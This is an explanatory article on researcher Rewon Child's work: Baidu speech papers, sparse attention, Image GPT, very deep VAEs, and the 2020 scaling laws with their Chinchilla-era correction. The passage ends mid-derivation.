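# Rewon Child and the scaling of language models

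## Rewon Child's career, public statements and the basic terms of scaling

Rewon Child is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on several of the papers behind large language models, the AI systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. At OpenAI he led the Sparse Transformer project (2019), which reduced the computation a model needs to process long inputs, and a year later he co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. He also co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) with Kaplan, McCandlish and seven others. They measured how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers make it bigger, train it on more data and use more computing power to train it.

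Understanding how AI improves requires asking how much of the gain comes from size and how much from better designs. Child has worked on both, mostly in teams, some of them very large, so a result in one of his papers is not evidence of what he personally thinks.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "She poured the tea into the", a decent model might give "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "piano" a probability close to zero.

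Training consists of doing this over and over on real text and correcting the model each time. The correction needs a number for how wrong the model was, and that number is the loss. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "cup" was right and the model gave it 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Had the model given it only 0.05, the loss would be about 3.0. Over a text of *N* tokens the loss is the average:

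$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts them all accordingly. A detector for a single spoken command can work with a couple of hundred thousand parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

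Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answer, which is the next token. A large pretrained model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, since every token has to pass through the model. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), a paper on speech recognition, puts one training run at tens of exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations. That would have taken a single graphics chip three to six weeks. The team cut this to three to five days by using 8 or 16 chips together.

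With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The ratio of training tokens to parameters describes this choice. Some recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For those models, the relevant figure is usually the number of these active parameters.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from parameters, data or compute. The formulas usually take the form of a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. If loss follows compute *C* as

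$$L = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

then every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−α</sup>. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen here only as an illustration, each tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11 percent. The second tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the first and buys the same percentage. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws of this kind, some of them holding across more than seven orders of magnitude, which is to say over a more than ten-million-fold range. Their practical appeal is that a developer can fit the curve on small, cheap models and estimate what a large one will do before paying for it.

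The last pair of terms concerns the inside of the model. Nearly all modern language models are Transformers, neural networks in which each position in the sequence draws information from other positions. The operation that does this is attention. For position *u*, the model computes a score *s* for each position *t* that it may look at, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of the information *h* at those positions:

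$$\alpha_{u,t} = \frac{e^{s_{u,t}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{u,t'}}}, \qquad c_u = \sum_t \alpha_{u,t}\, h_t$$

If a model compares every position with every earlier one, a text of 1,000 tokens requires roughly 500,000 scores and a text of 2,000 tokens roughly 2 million, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores. Sparse attention, the subject of Child's best-known paper as lead author, reduces this number by comparing each position with only a chosen subset of earlier positions.

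### Speech recognition at Baidu

Child's earliest papers come from the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He is an author of at least four, dated between December 2016 and July 2017, all about speech.

Some accounts also credit Child with Deep Speech 2, the lab's best-known system, which used a single neural network to transcribe speech in English and Mandarin. The original paper, by Amodei and colleagues, does not support this. Child is not among its 34 authors, and the acknowledgments do not mention him. The 2016 conference version has a different author list, so the original does not fully settle whether he contributed. But the first Baidu paper to list him as an author came a year after the original and cites Deep Speech 2 as existing work.

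The confusion could have arisen because Child's Baidu papers build directly on the system and he kept working with people who had made it. Dario Amodei, the first author, later co-wrote the scaling-laws paper with him at OpenAI.

The first of the four papers, *Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016), addresses the cost of labeling recordings. People have to transcribe each one, so it helps to know which are most worth transcribing. Huang, Child and colleagues tested a rule that picks the clips likely to change the model's parameters the most. Since the correct transcript isn't known in advance, the rule takes the model's 100 most likely guesses, calculates how much training on each would change the parameters, and weights the results by probability.

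The team started from a model trained on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used the rule to choose clips to label from another 1,700 hours. With 20 percent of that pool labeled, the rule led to 11 percent fewer word errors than random choice. It also matched the result of random choice with 40 percent labeled, so the team claimed that the rule can halve the labeling. The advantage shrank as more of the pool was labeled. At 40 percent, the word error rate was 21.26 percent, against 22.75 percent for random choice, and simpler rules based on the model's uncertainty did almost as well. Some of the clips that the new rule ranked highest and the uncertainty rules ranked low were short stretches of silence or filler words. The team could not tell whether these were useful or just noise.

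Size was the constraint in the next paper. Arık, Kliegl and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, built a detector for the spoken command "TalkType" that had to fit on a phone. Their model had about 230,000 parameters and reached 97.71 percent accuracy in fairly heavy noise, at one false alarm every two hours. (Deep Speech 2 appears here as a tool: the team used it to find where the keyword began and ended in each training clip.)

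Two of the side results bear on scaling. A model more than twelve times as large did only modestly better, missing 3.21 percent of the keywords in the development recordings, compared with 3.79 percent for the chosen model. Adding more recordings of the keyword soon stopped helping, which the team attributed to the small model's limited capacity. Adding counterexamples that the detector had mistaken for the keyword helped more.

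The third paper, *Reducing Bias in Production Speech Models* (Battenberg, Child and colleagues, 2017), reads oddly next to Child's later career because it argued that commercial speech systems suffer from errors that "cannot be overcome by 'scaling up'". The team used "bias" to mean wrong assumptions built into a model. For example, a live system has to transcribe while the person is still talking, so engineers often use layers that process only the audio received so far, although the next few sounds help to identify the current one. The team's remedies included a layer that waits for a short stretch of future audio and a trainable way of evening out loudness. They compared the redesigned model with the original and with a version of the original with twice the parameters.

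| | Original | Twice the parameters | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors, clean casual speech (%) | 5.90 | 5.00 | 5.80 |
| Word errors, distant microphone (%) | 35.05 | 30.60 | 26.49 |
| Word errors, names (%) | 19.73 | 19.30 | 17.40 |
| Word errors, overall (%) | 18.46 | 17.46 | 15.74 |
| Delay after the last audio arrives (milliseconds) | 112 | 25,933 | 153 |

The redesign performed best overall, and the doubled model was too slow to use, with a delay of almost 26 seconds. But the evidence is narrower than the slogan, because the comparison covers a single doubling of the parameters on the same data, while the paper defines scaling up as increasing both model size and data. The bigger model was also the best of the three on clean speech. The paper's finding seems to apply to products that must answer quickly, and not to be a general case against scale.

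More data does matter in the fourth paper, *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which compared three ways of converting speech to text. The older method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), predicts each character without using the characters it has already predicted, so it relies on a separate language model to correct the spelling. The RNN-Transducer and the attention model both use their earlier output, and can learn something about the language from the speech data itself.

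On the Switchboard portion of a public test of telephone calls, CTC with a language model got 9.0 percent of words wrong. Without a language model, the RNN-Transducer got 8.5 percent wrong and the attention model 8.6 percent. On the harder CallHome portion, the attention model did slightly worse than CTC, at 17.8 percent against 17.7, though the abstract presents the results as a clear win for both newer methods. On Baidu's own corpus of about 10,000 hours, with an outside language model, the three error rates were within a tenth of a percentage point of one another.

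The order reversed on the much smaller Wall Street Journal dataset, where CTC with a language model had an error rate of 10.08 percent and the other two were just above 14 percent. The team's explanation was that the newer models had not been trained on enough speech to learn the language on their own. So a method with fewer built-in assumptions can do worse on a small dataset and catch up on a large one, and a researcher who tests only at small scale may discard a design that would work well with more data. The attention model also failed on a clip of near silence, producing a long string of "get to get to get to".

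### From OpenAI to Microsoft

By 2019 Child was at OpenAI, where he worked on the Sparse Transformer and GPT-2, and a January 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues lists him there. An online bibliography, *Rewon Child*, lists at least 13 of his papers from 2016 to 2023. One of them, a 2021 paper on image models, followed from his OpenAI research.

Child's own career summary does not explicitly mention his next step, at the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) lists NVIDIA as his affiliation. The paper, released in January 2022 by a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA team, describes a language model with 530 billion parameters. Three of his NVIDIA co-authors, Jared Casper, Patrick LeGresley and Bryan Catanzaro, had co-written Deep Speech 2. The paper does not give the dates he joined or left NVIDIA.

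The evidence for Child's time at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, is less direct. *PaLM* (2023), the journal paper on a large Google language model, lists him among its many authors, and dblp, a computer-science bibliography, confirms the credit. But authorship does not prove employment, and on his homepage he describes both this model and the NVIDIA one as collaborations.

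Child next joined the founding team of Inflection AI, a startup that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman launched in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Inflection trained its own language models and used them in a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff without buying the company. The Information reported that month that Microsoft had agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The new hires formed a division called Microsoft AI, led by Suleyman.

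There are no known reports that Child has since changed employers, but this is weak evidence that he has the same employer in late 2026, because his homepage is undated.

### What Child has said in public

The homepage is also the only public statement of Child's views that has come to light. On it, he describes his aim in one sentence: "I'm working to make machines more helpful through unsupervised learning that scales." Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabeled data, and predicting the next token is the most successful example. A method scales if it keeps improving as the model, the data and the compute grow. This aim marks a change of method from his work at Baidu. In 2016 he was helping to halve the number of recordings that people had to label, whereas pretraining on raw text needs no labels.

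The rest of the page summarizes his career, with a few phrases that hint at how he sees it. He credits the GPT papers with showing "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that nobody specifically trained for. He also mentions work on reducing the limitations of those techniques, and gives his image models as the example. He evidently thinks these limitations are worth working on, but he does not say what they are or whether more compute would remove them.

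Child uses the handle @RewonFC on social media, but no datable post of his about compute, scaling, progress or risk has surfaced. Nor has any statement by him on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), on how soon very powerful AI might arrive, or on regulation. Talks or interviews that cover these subjects may exist. His employers' positions can't be assumed to be his. Schwartz (2026), in *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, reported on December 1 that Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wants safety to take priority as experimental systems grow more capable, but nothing public shows whether Child shares that view.

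## Sparse attention and deep image models

Full attention compares every position in a sequence with every other, which is manageable for a few paragraphs of text. But a color photograph of only 64 by 64 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue, is a sequence of 12,288 bytes. Full attention over that sequence takes about 151 million comparisons in each layer of the network.

Memory is a problem too. In OpenAI's *Generative modeling with sparse transformers* (2019), Child and his colleague Scott Gray estimated that the attention weights of a 64-layer Transformer take 1 GB of memory for 1,024 text tokens and 154 GB for a single photograph of this size. Graphics chips of the time typically had 12 to 32 GB.

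### The strided and fixed patterns

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), Child, Gray and colleagues first trained a 128-layer Transformer with full attention on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and plotted which pixels each layer used. Many early layers used only nearby pixels, layers 19 and 20 split their attention between rows and columns, and most of the later layers gave weight to very few positions. This suggested that most of the comparisons between pixels were unnecessary. A few layers used the whole image in ways that depended on its content, which no pattern chosen in advance could reproduce exactly. The team wanted to find out how much this limitation mattered.

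Their strided pattern replaces full attention with two cheaper steps. For position *i* and a chosen stride *l*, the steps cover these positions:

$$A_i^{(1)} = \{i-l, \dots, i\}, \qquad A_i^{(2)} = \{j \le i : (i-j) \bmod l = 0\}$$

One step covers the last *l* positions, and the other covers every *l*-th position back to the start. In an image, these are roughly the pixel's row and column.

Together, the two steps can connect any position to any earlier one. Suppose the stride is 100 and position 5,000 needs information from position 1,234. In the first step, position 1,300 picks it up, because 1,234 is among the 100 positions before it. In the second step, position 5,000 reads position 1,300, which is 37 strides back. But position 1,300 has to pass on this information along with everything else it has collected.

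Each position makes about *l* comparisons in the first step and at most *n*/*l* in the second. The sum is smallest when *l* is the square root of *n*, which gives a total of

$$n\left(l + \frac{n}{l}\right) = 2n\sqrt{n}$$

For *n* = 12,288 this is about 2.7 million comparisons, about 55 times fewer than the 151 million for full attention. Both figures include later positions, which a model predicting the next token never uses. Without those, the counts are about 2 million and 75 million, a saving of about 37-fold. Making the sequence four times as long doubles the saving.

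Text has no rows or columns, so there is no reason to expect the word exactly 37 strides back to be useful. For text, the team used a fixed pattern that divides the sequence into blocks of length *l*. Each position attends to the earlier positions in its own block and to the last *c* positions of every earlier block, which are trained to act as summaries. One summary position per block was too few, so the team used 8, 16 or 32, which required more computation. In the main text experiment, each block had 128 positions, and 32 of them were summaries. Each position could therefore attend to a quarter of the text in earlier blocks, which reduced computation about fourfold, far less than 55-fold.

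### Training the sparse models

To make the patterns useful, the team also had to reduce the memory used in training. Training software normally stores each layer's attention weights until it uses them to calculate the corrections to the parameters. The team's software discarded the weights and recalculated them when needed. This took more arithmetic, but the software only had to hold one layer's weights at a time, which cut the memory for a photograph from 154 GB to 2.4 GB. With this change alone, the team could train networks with full attention and hundreds of layers on sequences of 16,384 positions.

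They also wrote their own kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics chip. These chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, so the kernels first gather the scattered positions into blocks. The kernels also skip the later positions that the model isn't allowed to use, which halves the computation.

The last change was to the parameters' starting values. Each layer of a Transformer adds two contributions to a running total, so a network with *N* layers makes 2*N* additions, and a deep network can become unstable. Child and colleagues multiplied the initial weights in the final step of computing each contribution by 1/√(2*N*), which keeps the total at about the same size regardless of depth.

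They then compared the patterns on CIFAR-10 and on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. The scores are in bits per byte, the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over bytes. A score of 1 means the model could in principle compress the file to an eighth of its size.

| | Text: bits per byte | Text: time per step | Images: bits per byte | Images: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
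| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.31 | 2.82 | 0.54 |
| Fixed pattern | 0.99 | 0.55 | 2.85 | 0.47 |
| Strided pattern | 1.13 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 0.38 |

On each dataset the better sparse pattern was faster than full attention and had a slightly lower loss. The team offered two possible explanations: the patterns may suit the data, or full attention may be harder to train. The reductions in loss were small, though, and the wrong pattern raised the loss by much more, as the strided pattern did on text. The method therefore depended on knowing the data well enough to choose the right pattern. The speedups of 2.4 times on text and 1.4 times on images were also well below the theoretical reduction in operations, partly because attention is only some of the work in each layer.

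The models still set records. The text model, with 95 million parameters, matched the 0.99 bits per byte of an earlier Transformer with 277 million. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a 152-million-parameter model scored 3.44 bits per byte, beating the previous best of 3.52. It trained for a week on 64 chips. There was no full-attention model to compare it with on that dataset.

On enwik8, the score improved steadily as the team raised the minimum amount of preceding text available to the model, from 0.9952 with at least 6,144 tokens to 0.9908 with at least 12,160. The model evidently used some of the distant text, but the gain was less than half a percent.

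The paper claims that attention can handle sequences of a million steps or more. To test this, the team trained models on classical music recordings at three sequence lengths, using the largest model that would fit on one 16 GB chip at each length.

| Sequence length | Parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 152 million | 1.97 |
| 262,144 | 25 million | 2.17 |
| 1,048,576 | 3 million | 2.99 |

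A million steps is about 87 seconds of sound at the sampling rate the team used. The test shows that a sequence this long fits in memory, but only alongside a tiny model, which had by far the worst score. The samples the team released sounded coherent and were about five seconds long; quality fell quickly beyond that. Since length and model size changed together, the test can't show whether a longer context would help a model of the same size.

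### Image GPT

The next image project kept full attention. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford, Child and colleagues used the code of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to train a model to predict pixels instead of words. The only thing they took from the Sparse Transformer was its way of setting the initial weights.

The researchers tested whether training a model to predict pixels would also teach it what the images showed. To reduce computation, they shrank the images to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels and limited the colors to a palette of 512, so that each pixel became one token. The model read the pixels row by row and had no built-in knowledge that an image has two dimensions.

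The team tested this mainly with a linear probe. They froze the trained model, took the numbers that one of its layers produced for each image, and trained a linear classifier to name the object from them. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the layer has already separated the categories. On CIFAR-10, the probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent for SimCLR, a leading method that also learns without labels. When the team trained the whole model further on labeled examples, its accuracy rose to 99.0 percent, matching the best model pretrained on labeled images.

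The probe worked best on layers in the middle of the network. Using the final layer instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggested that the first half of the network builds a representation of the whole image and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel.

Larger models had much higher probe accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy at the lowest resolution rose from 41.9 percent with 76 million parameters to 54.5 percent with 455 million and 60.3 percent with 1.4 billion. A 6.8-billion-parameter model, trained on more images at a higher resolution, reached 68.7 percent, or 72.0 percent when the probe combined five layers. SimCLR reached 76.5 percent with 375 million parameters.

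According to OpenAI's account of the project, *Image GPT*, training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 2,500 chip-days, roughly 35 times the 70 or so needed by a rival method with similar accuracy. OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and said the compute required ruled out practical use in vision. It argued that compute can replace hand-built knowledge of a subject, which would matter most in fields where nobody knows what knowledge to build in. The results support that argument, but the amount of compute was hard to justify.

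### Very deep VAEs

Both of these models generate an image one value at a time. More efficient attention makes each run of the network faster, but the Sparse Transformer still needs 12,288 runs to produce a 64-by-64 image. Child (2020) looked for a way to generate images with fewer runs in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, the only one of the three papers that he wrote alone.

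A variational autoencoder (VAE) first chooses values for a set of latent variables, hidden numbers that describe the image, and then produces all the pixels from them at once. During training a second network, the encoder, looks at a real image *x* and proposes latent values *z* that could have produced it. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

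The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes latent values that the model would be unlikely to produce on its own.

In a hierarchical VAE the latent variables come in layers, and each layer depends on those before it. The first layers describe the image at a very coarse resolution and later ones fill in detail. Child's argument was that such a model, with enough layers, can do anything that an autoregressive model can, meaning one that predicts each value from the previous ones. Suppose there is one layer for every value in the image, and the encoder simply copies the first value into the first latent variable, the second into the second, and so on. The generator copies them back. Reconstruction is then perfect, the bound is exact, and all that remains is

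$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is the autoregressive model. For a 32-by-32 image this construction takes 3,072 layers, while the deepest earlier VAE that Child cites had 30. He expected far fewer to be enough in practice, because many parts of an image are independent once the overall layout is settled, and a single layer can produce them all together. The argument concerns what a deep VAE can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. The supporting proof for shorter hierarchies also assumes more flexible probability distributions than the bell curves that Child used, as he acknowledged.

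To test depth by itself, he divided a 48-layer network into groups of neighboring layers and made the layers within each group work independently. This reduced the effective depth but kept all 41 million parameters. On 32-by-32 ImageNet pictures, the loss fell from 4.30 at a depth of 3 to 4.18 at 6, 4.06 at 12, 3.98 at 24 and 3.95 at 48. Each doubling of depth helped, but the last reduced the loss by only a quarter as much as the first.

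Very deep VAEs were hard to train. Occasionally an update to the parameters was large enough to wreck the model, so Child skipped those updates, which were fewer than one in 10,000. He also scaled down the initial weights, much as in the Sparse Transformer. Without this scaling, a 75-layer test network failed to train.

The table compares his final models with the Sparse Transformer and the PixelCNN family, the autoregressive models he set out to beat. Scores are in bits per dimension, which for images is the same as bits per byte.

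| | PixelCNN family | Sparse Transformer | Very deep VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.92 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.57 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Network runs per 64-by-64 image | 12,288 | 12,288 | 1 |

The title's claim is true of PixelCNN but not of Child's own earlier model, which still scored better. The VAE's advantage was that it generated samples thousands of times faster than PixelCNN. It also scaled to images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with about the same training resources, although Child noted that the model was too small to capture their detail well.

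Diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps, powered most of the well-known image generators of the next few years. In that sense they displaced both of Child's approaches to images. But Child had already noted in his paper that a diffusion model can be seen as a deep VAE with a fixed encoder, and that its success was consistent with his finding about depth. He claimed that his VAE had the advantage of generating an image in a single run, but researchers gave that up for better pictures.

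### What lasted of sparse attention

For language models, the main challenge to sparse attention came from a faster way of computing full attention. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao and colleagues observed that many approximate methods did less arithmetic without running faster, and that few people had adopted them. Moving numbers between a chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast one was often the bottleneck. FlashAttention works through the sequence in tiles that fit in the fast memory, and gives the same result as ordinary attention. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it typically runs two to three times as fast as standard implementations, and its memory use grows in proportion to the sequence's length. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length.

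This removed much of the original case for sparse attention at moderate sequence lengths, and the strided and fixed patterns did not become standard. A simpler relative, sliding-window attention, did. Each position attends only to the most recent tokens. Developers use it in most layers of a model and keep full attention in the rest. Child and colleagues had mentioned a series of purely local layers as a possible variation. They did not invent local attention, and cited a 2018 image model that used it.

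Windows are increasingly used to save memory when a model runs. A model generating text keeps a record of every earlier token in each layer, known as the key-value cache, which can take up a lot of memory for long documents. A window layer only needs to keep the latest tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with five local layers for every global one, where each local layer has a window of 1,024 tokens. At a context of 131,072 tokens, six such layers together store about 136,000 token records, while six global layers would store about 786,000.

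Google DeepMind found that even seven local layers per global one barely changed the model's prediction error. But that error is averaged over all tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict from nearby text, so it could hide failures on the few that depend on something far back. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) offers a possible reason that so few global layers are enough: even in models trained with full attention, many parts specialize in nearby text and only a few handle long distances. The 2019 plots of CIFAR-10 had shown something similar.

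OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the Sparse Transformer paper directly for its alternation of full-attention layers with layers limited to 128-token windows, a layout it takes from GPT-3. The link to Child's work is weaker at Microsoft AI, the division that Child joined. Its 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a base model called MAI-Base-1 with five local layers, each with a 512-token window, for every global layer. The report cites Gemma 3 for this arrangement and Longformer, a 2020 model from another group, for the local attention. Both gpt-oss and MAI-Base-1 combine their sparse patterns with versions of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for exact attention.

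Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 publicly documented releases from 14 model families. They found that attention designs remained varied and that a growing number of models mixed several kinds of attention.

One newer kind of sparse attention is close to what Child and Gray hoped for. In their 2019 post, they called their patterns "only preliminary steps" and singled out learned patterns as particularly promising. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, now uses learned patterns in its large models. As *IndexCache* (2026) explains, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. The indexer first learns by imitating full attention, so nobody has to guess the structure of the data in advance.

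The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, though with much less computation than full attention. DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list fourfold by compressing tokens, but at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens the indexer still accounts for much of the delay, according to *SPIN* (2026). The paper proposes making the indexer itself sparse. Skipping 57 percent of the blocks it would have scored raised the model's output by 13.9 percent.

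## The 2020 scaling laws and their later correction

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Its answer influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but it was wrong in one important respect.

According to the paper's contribution note, Child developed the optimized Transformer implementation with Tom Brown, Scott Gray and Alec Radford, while Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Most of the experiments presumably used that implementation. The note doesn't link Child to the curve fitting or the resulting advice.

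### What the experiments measured

The team trained language models on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to nearly the whole collection. The team also varied the models' shape, for example by making them deeper and narrower. Most runs made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each using a batch of about 524,000 tokens split into inputs of 1,024 tokens.

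The team left embeddings out of their parameter counts, a choice that later proved important. Embeddings are the tables that turn each token in the vocabulary, and its position, into a list of numbers. Counting them blurred the trend, but when they were left out, models of different depths fell on a single curve.

The results fitted three power laws, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the compute:

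$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constants *N<sub>c</sub>*, *D<sub>c</sub>* and *C<sub>c</sub>* depend on details such as the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent, but only if there is enough data. Ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20 percent if the model is large enough to use it. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, cuts it by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

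The shape of a Transformer had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. But Transformers did outperform LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones.

### Bigger models or more text

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The cost of a training run is therefore about

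$$C \approx 6ND$$

so doubling the model at a fixed budget means halving the text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>, which leaves the number of tokens to grow as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. The team also advised stopping early, with the loss still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach. They estimated that this takes 65 percent less compute than training a smaller model to within 2 percent of its limit. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

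They also noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. If the data grows as slowly as they advised, the law for data allows the loss to fall only as about *C*<sup>−0.03</sup>, while the law for compute has it falling as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>. The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10<sup>24</sup> operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier.

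### Chinchilla

A DeepMind team reached that scale two years later with different advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. (One of the authors, Karén Simonyan, co-founded Inflection AI.) They estimated the best model size in three ways:

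- They took the training curves of all their models and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed the compute, trained models of different sizes, and found the size with the lowest loss by fitting a parabola.
- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the results.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute means 3.2 times as much text and a model larger by the same factor. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while the DeepMind rule gives 32 times for both.

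The formula shows where the answer comes from:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little training data. Replacing *D* with *C*/(6*N*) and minimizing the loss gives a best model size proportional to *C*<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>. If α and β are equal, the best model size is proportional to the square root of *C*.

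The team tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters. The table applies the formula to both models, using the fitted constants that Pearce and Song (2024) quote in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. The last two rows give measured scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests.

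| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Total predicted loss, with *E* = 1.693 | 1.967 | 1.920 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench accuracy (%) | 54.4 | 65.1 |

By this estimate, lack of data hurt Gopher's performance four times as much as lack of size. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run. The comparison is a strong test of the rule but not a perfectly clean one, because the team also changed the optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters) and, slightly, the vocabulary. It also covers only one pair of large models.

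### Why the two answers differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and measured the loss partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved.

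This explanation, though plausible, accounts for little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then made one correction at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on two collections of web text.

| | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
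|---|---|---|
| 2020 method reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The biggest correction was to include the computation done by the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out along with the embeddings. Omitting it understated the total computation by about 10 percent in the largest models and about 90 percent in the smallest.

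The second problem was the warmup, which in 2020 lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The small models should have finished training around that point or earlier. They needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made them appear to need more data than they did. The third problem was the batch size. With 524,000 tokens per update, a small model on a small compute budget got only a few hundred updates, so Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and other optimizer settings separately for each model. They got an exponent of almost exactly 0.5 without learning-rate decay, so decay can't be essential to the DeepMind result.

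The reproduction starts well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.717, close to the published 0.73, when they restored the old warmup and counting but kept their own tuned settings.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they estimated the total number of parameters as

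$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

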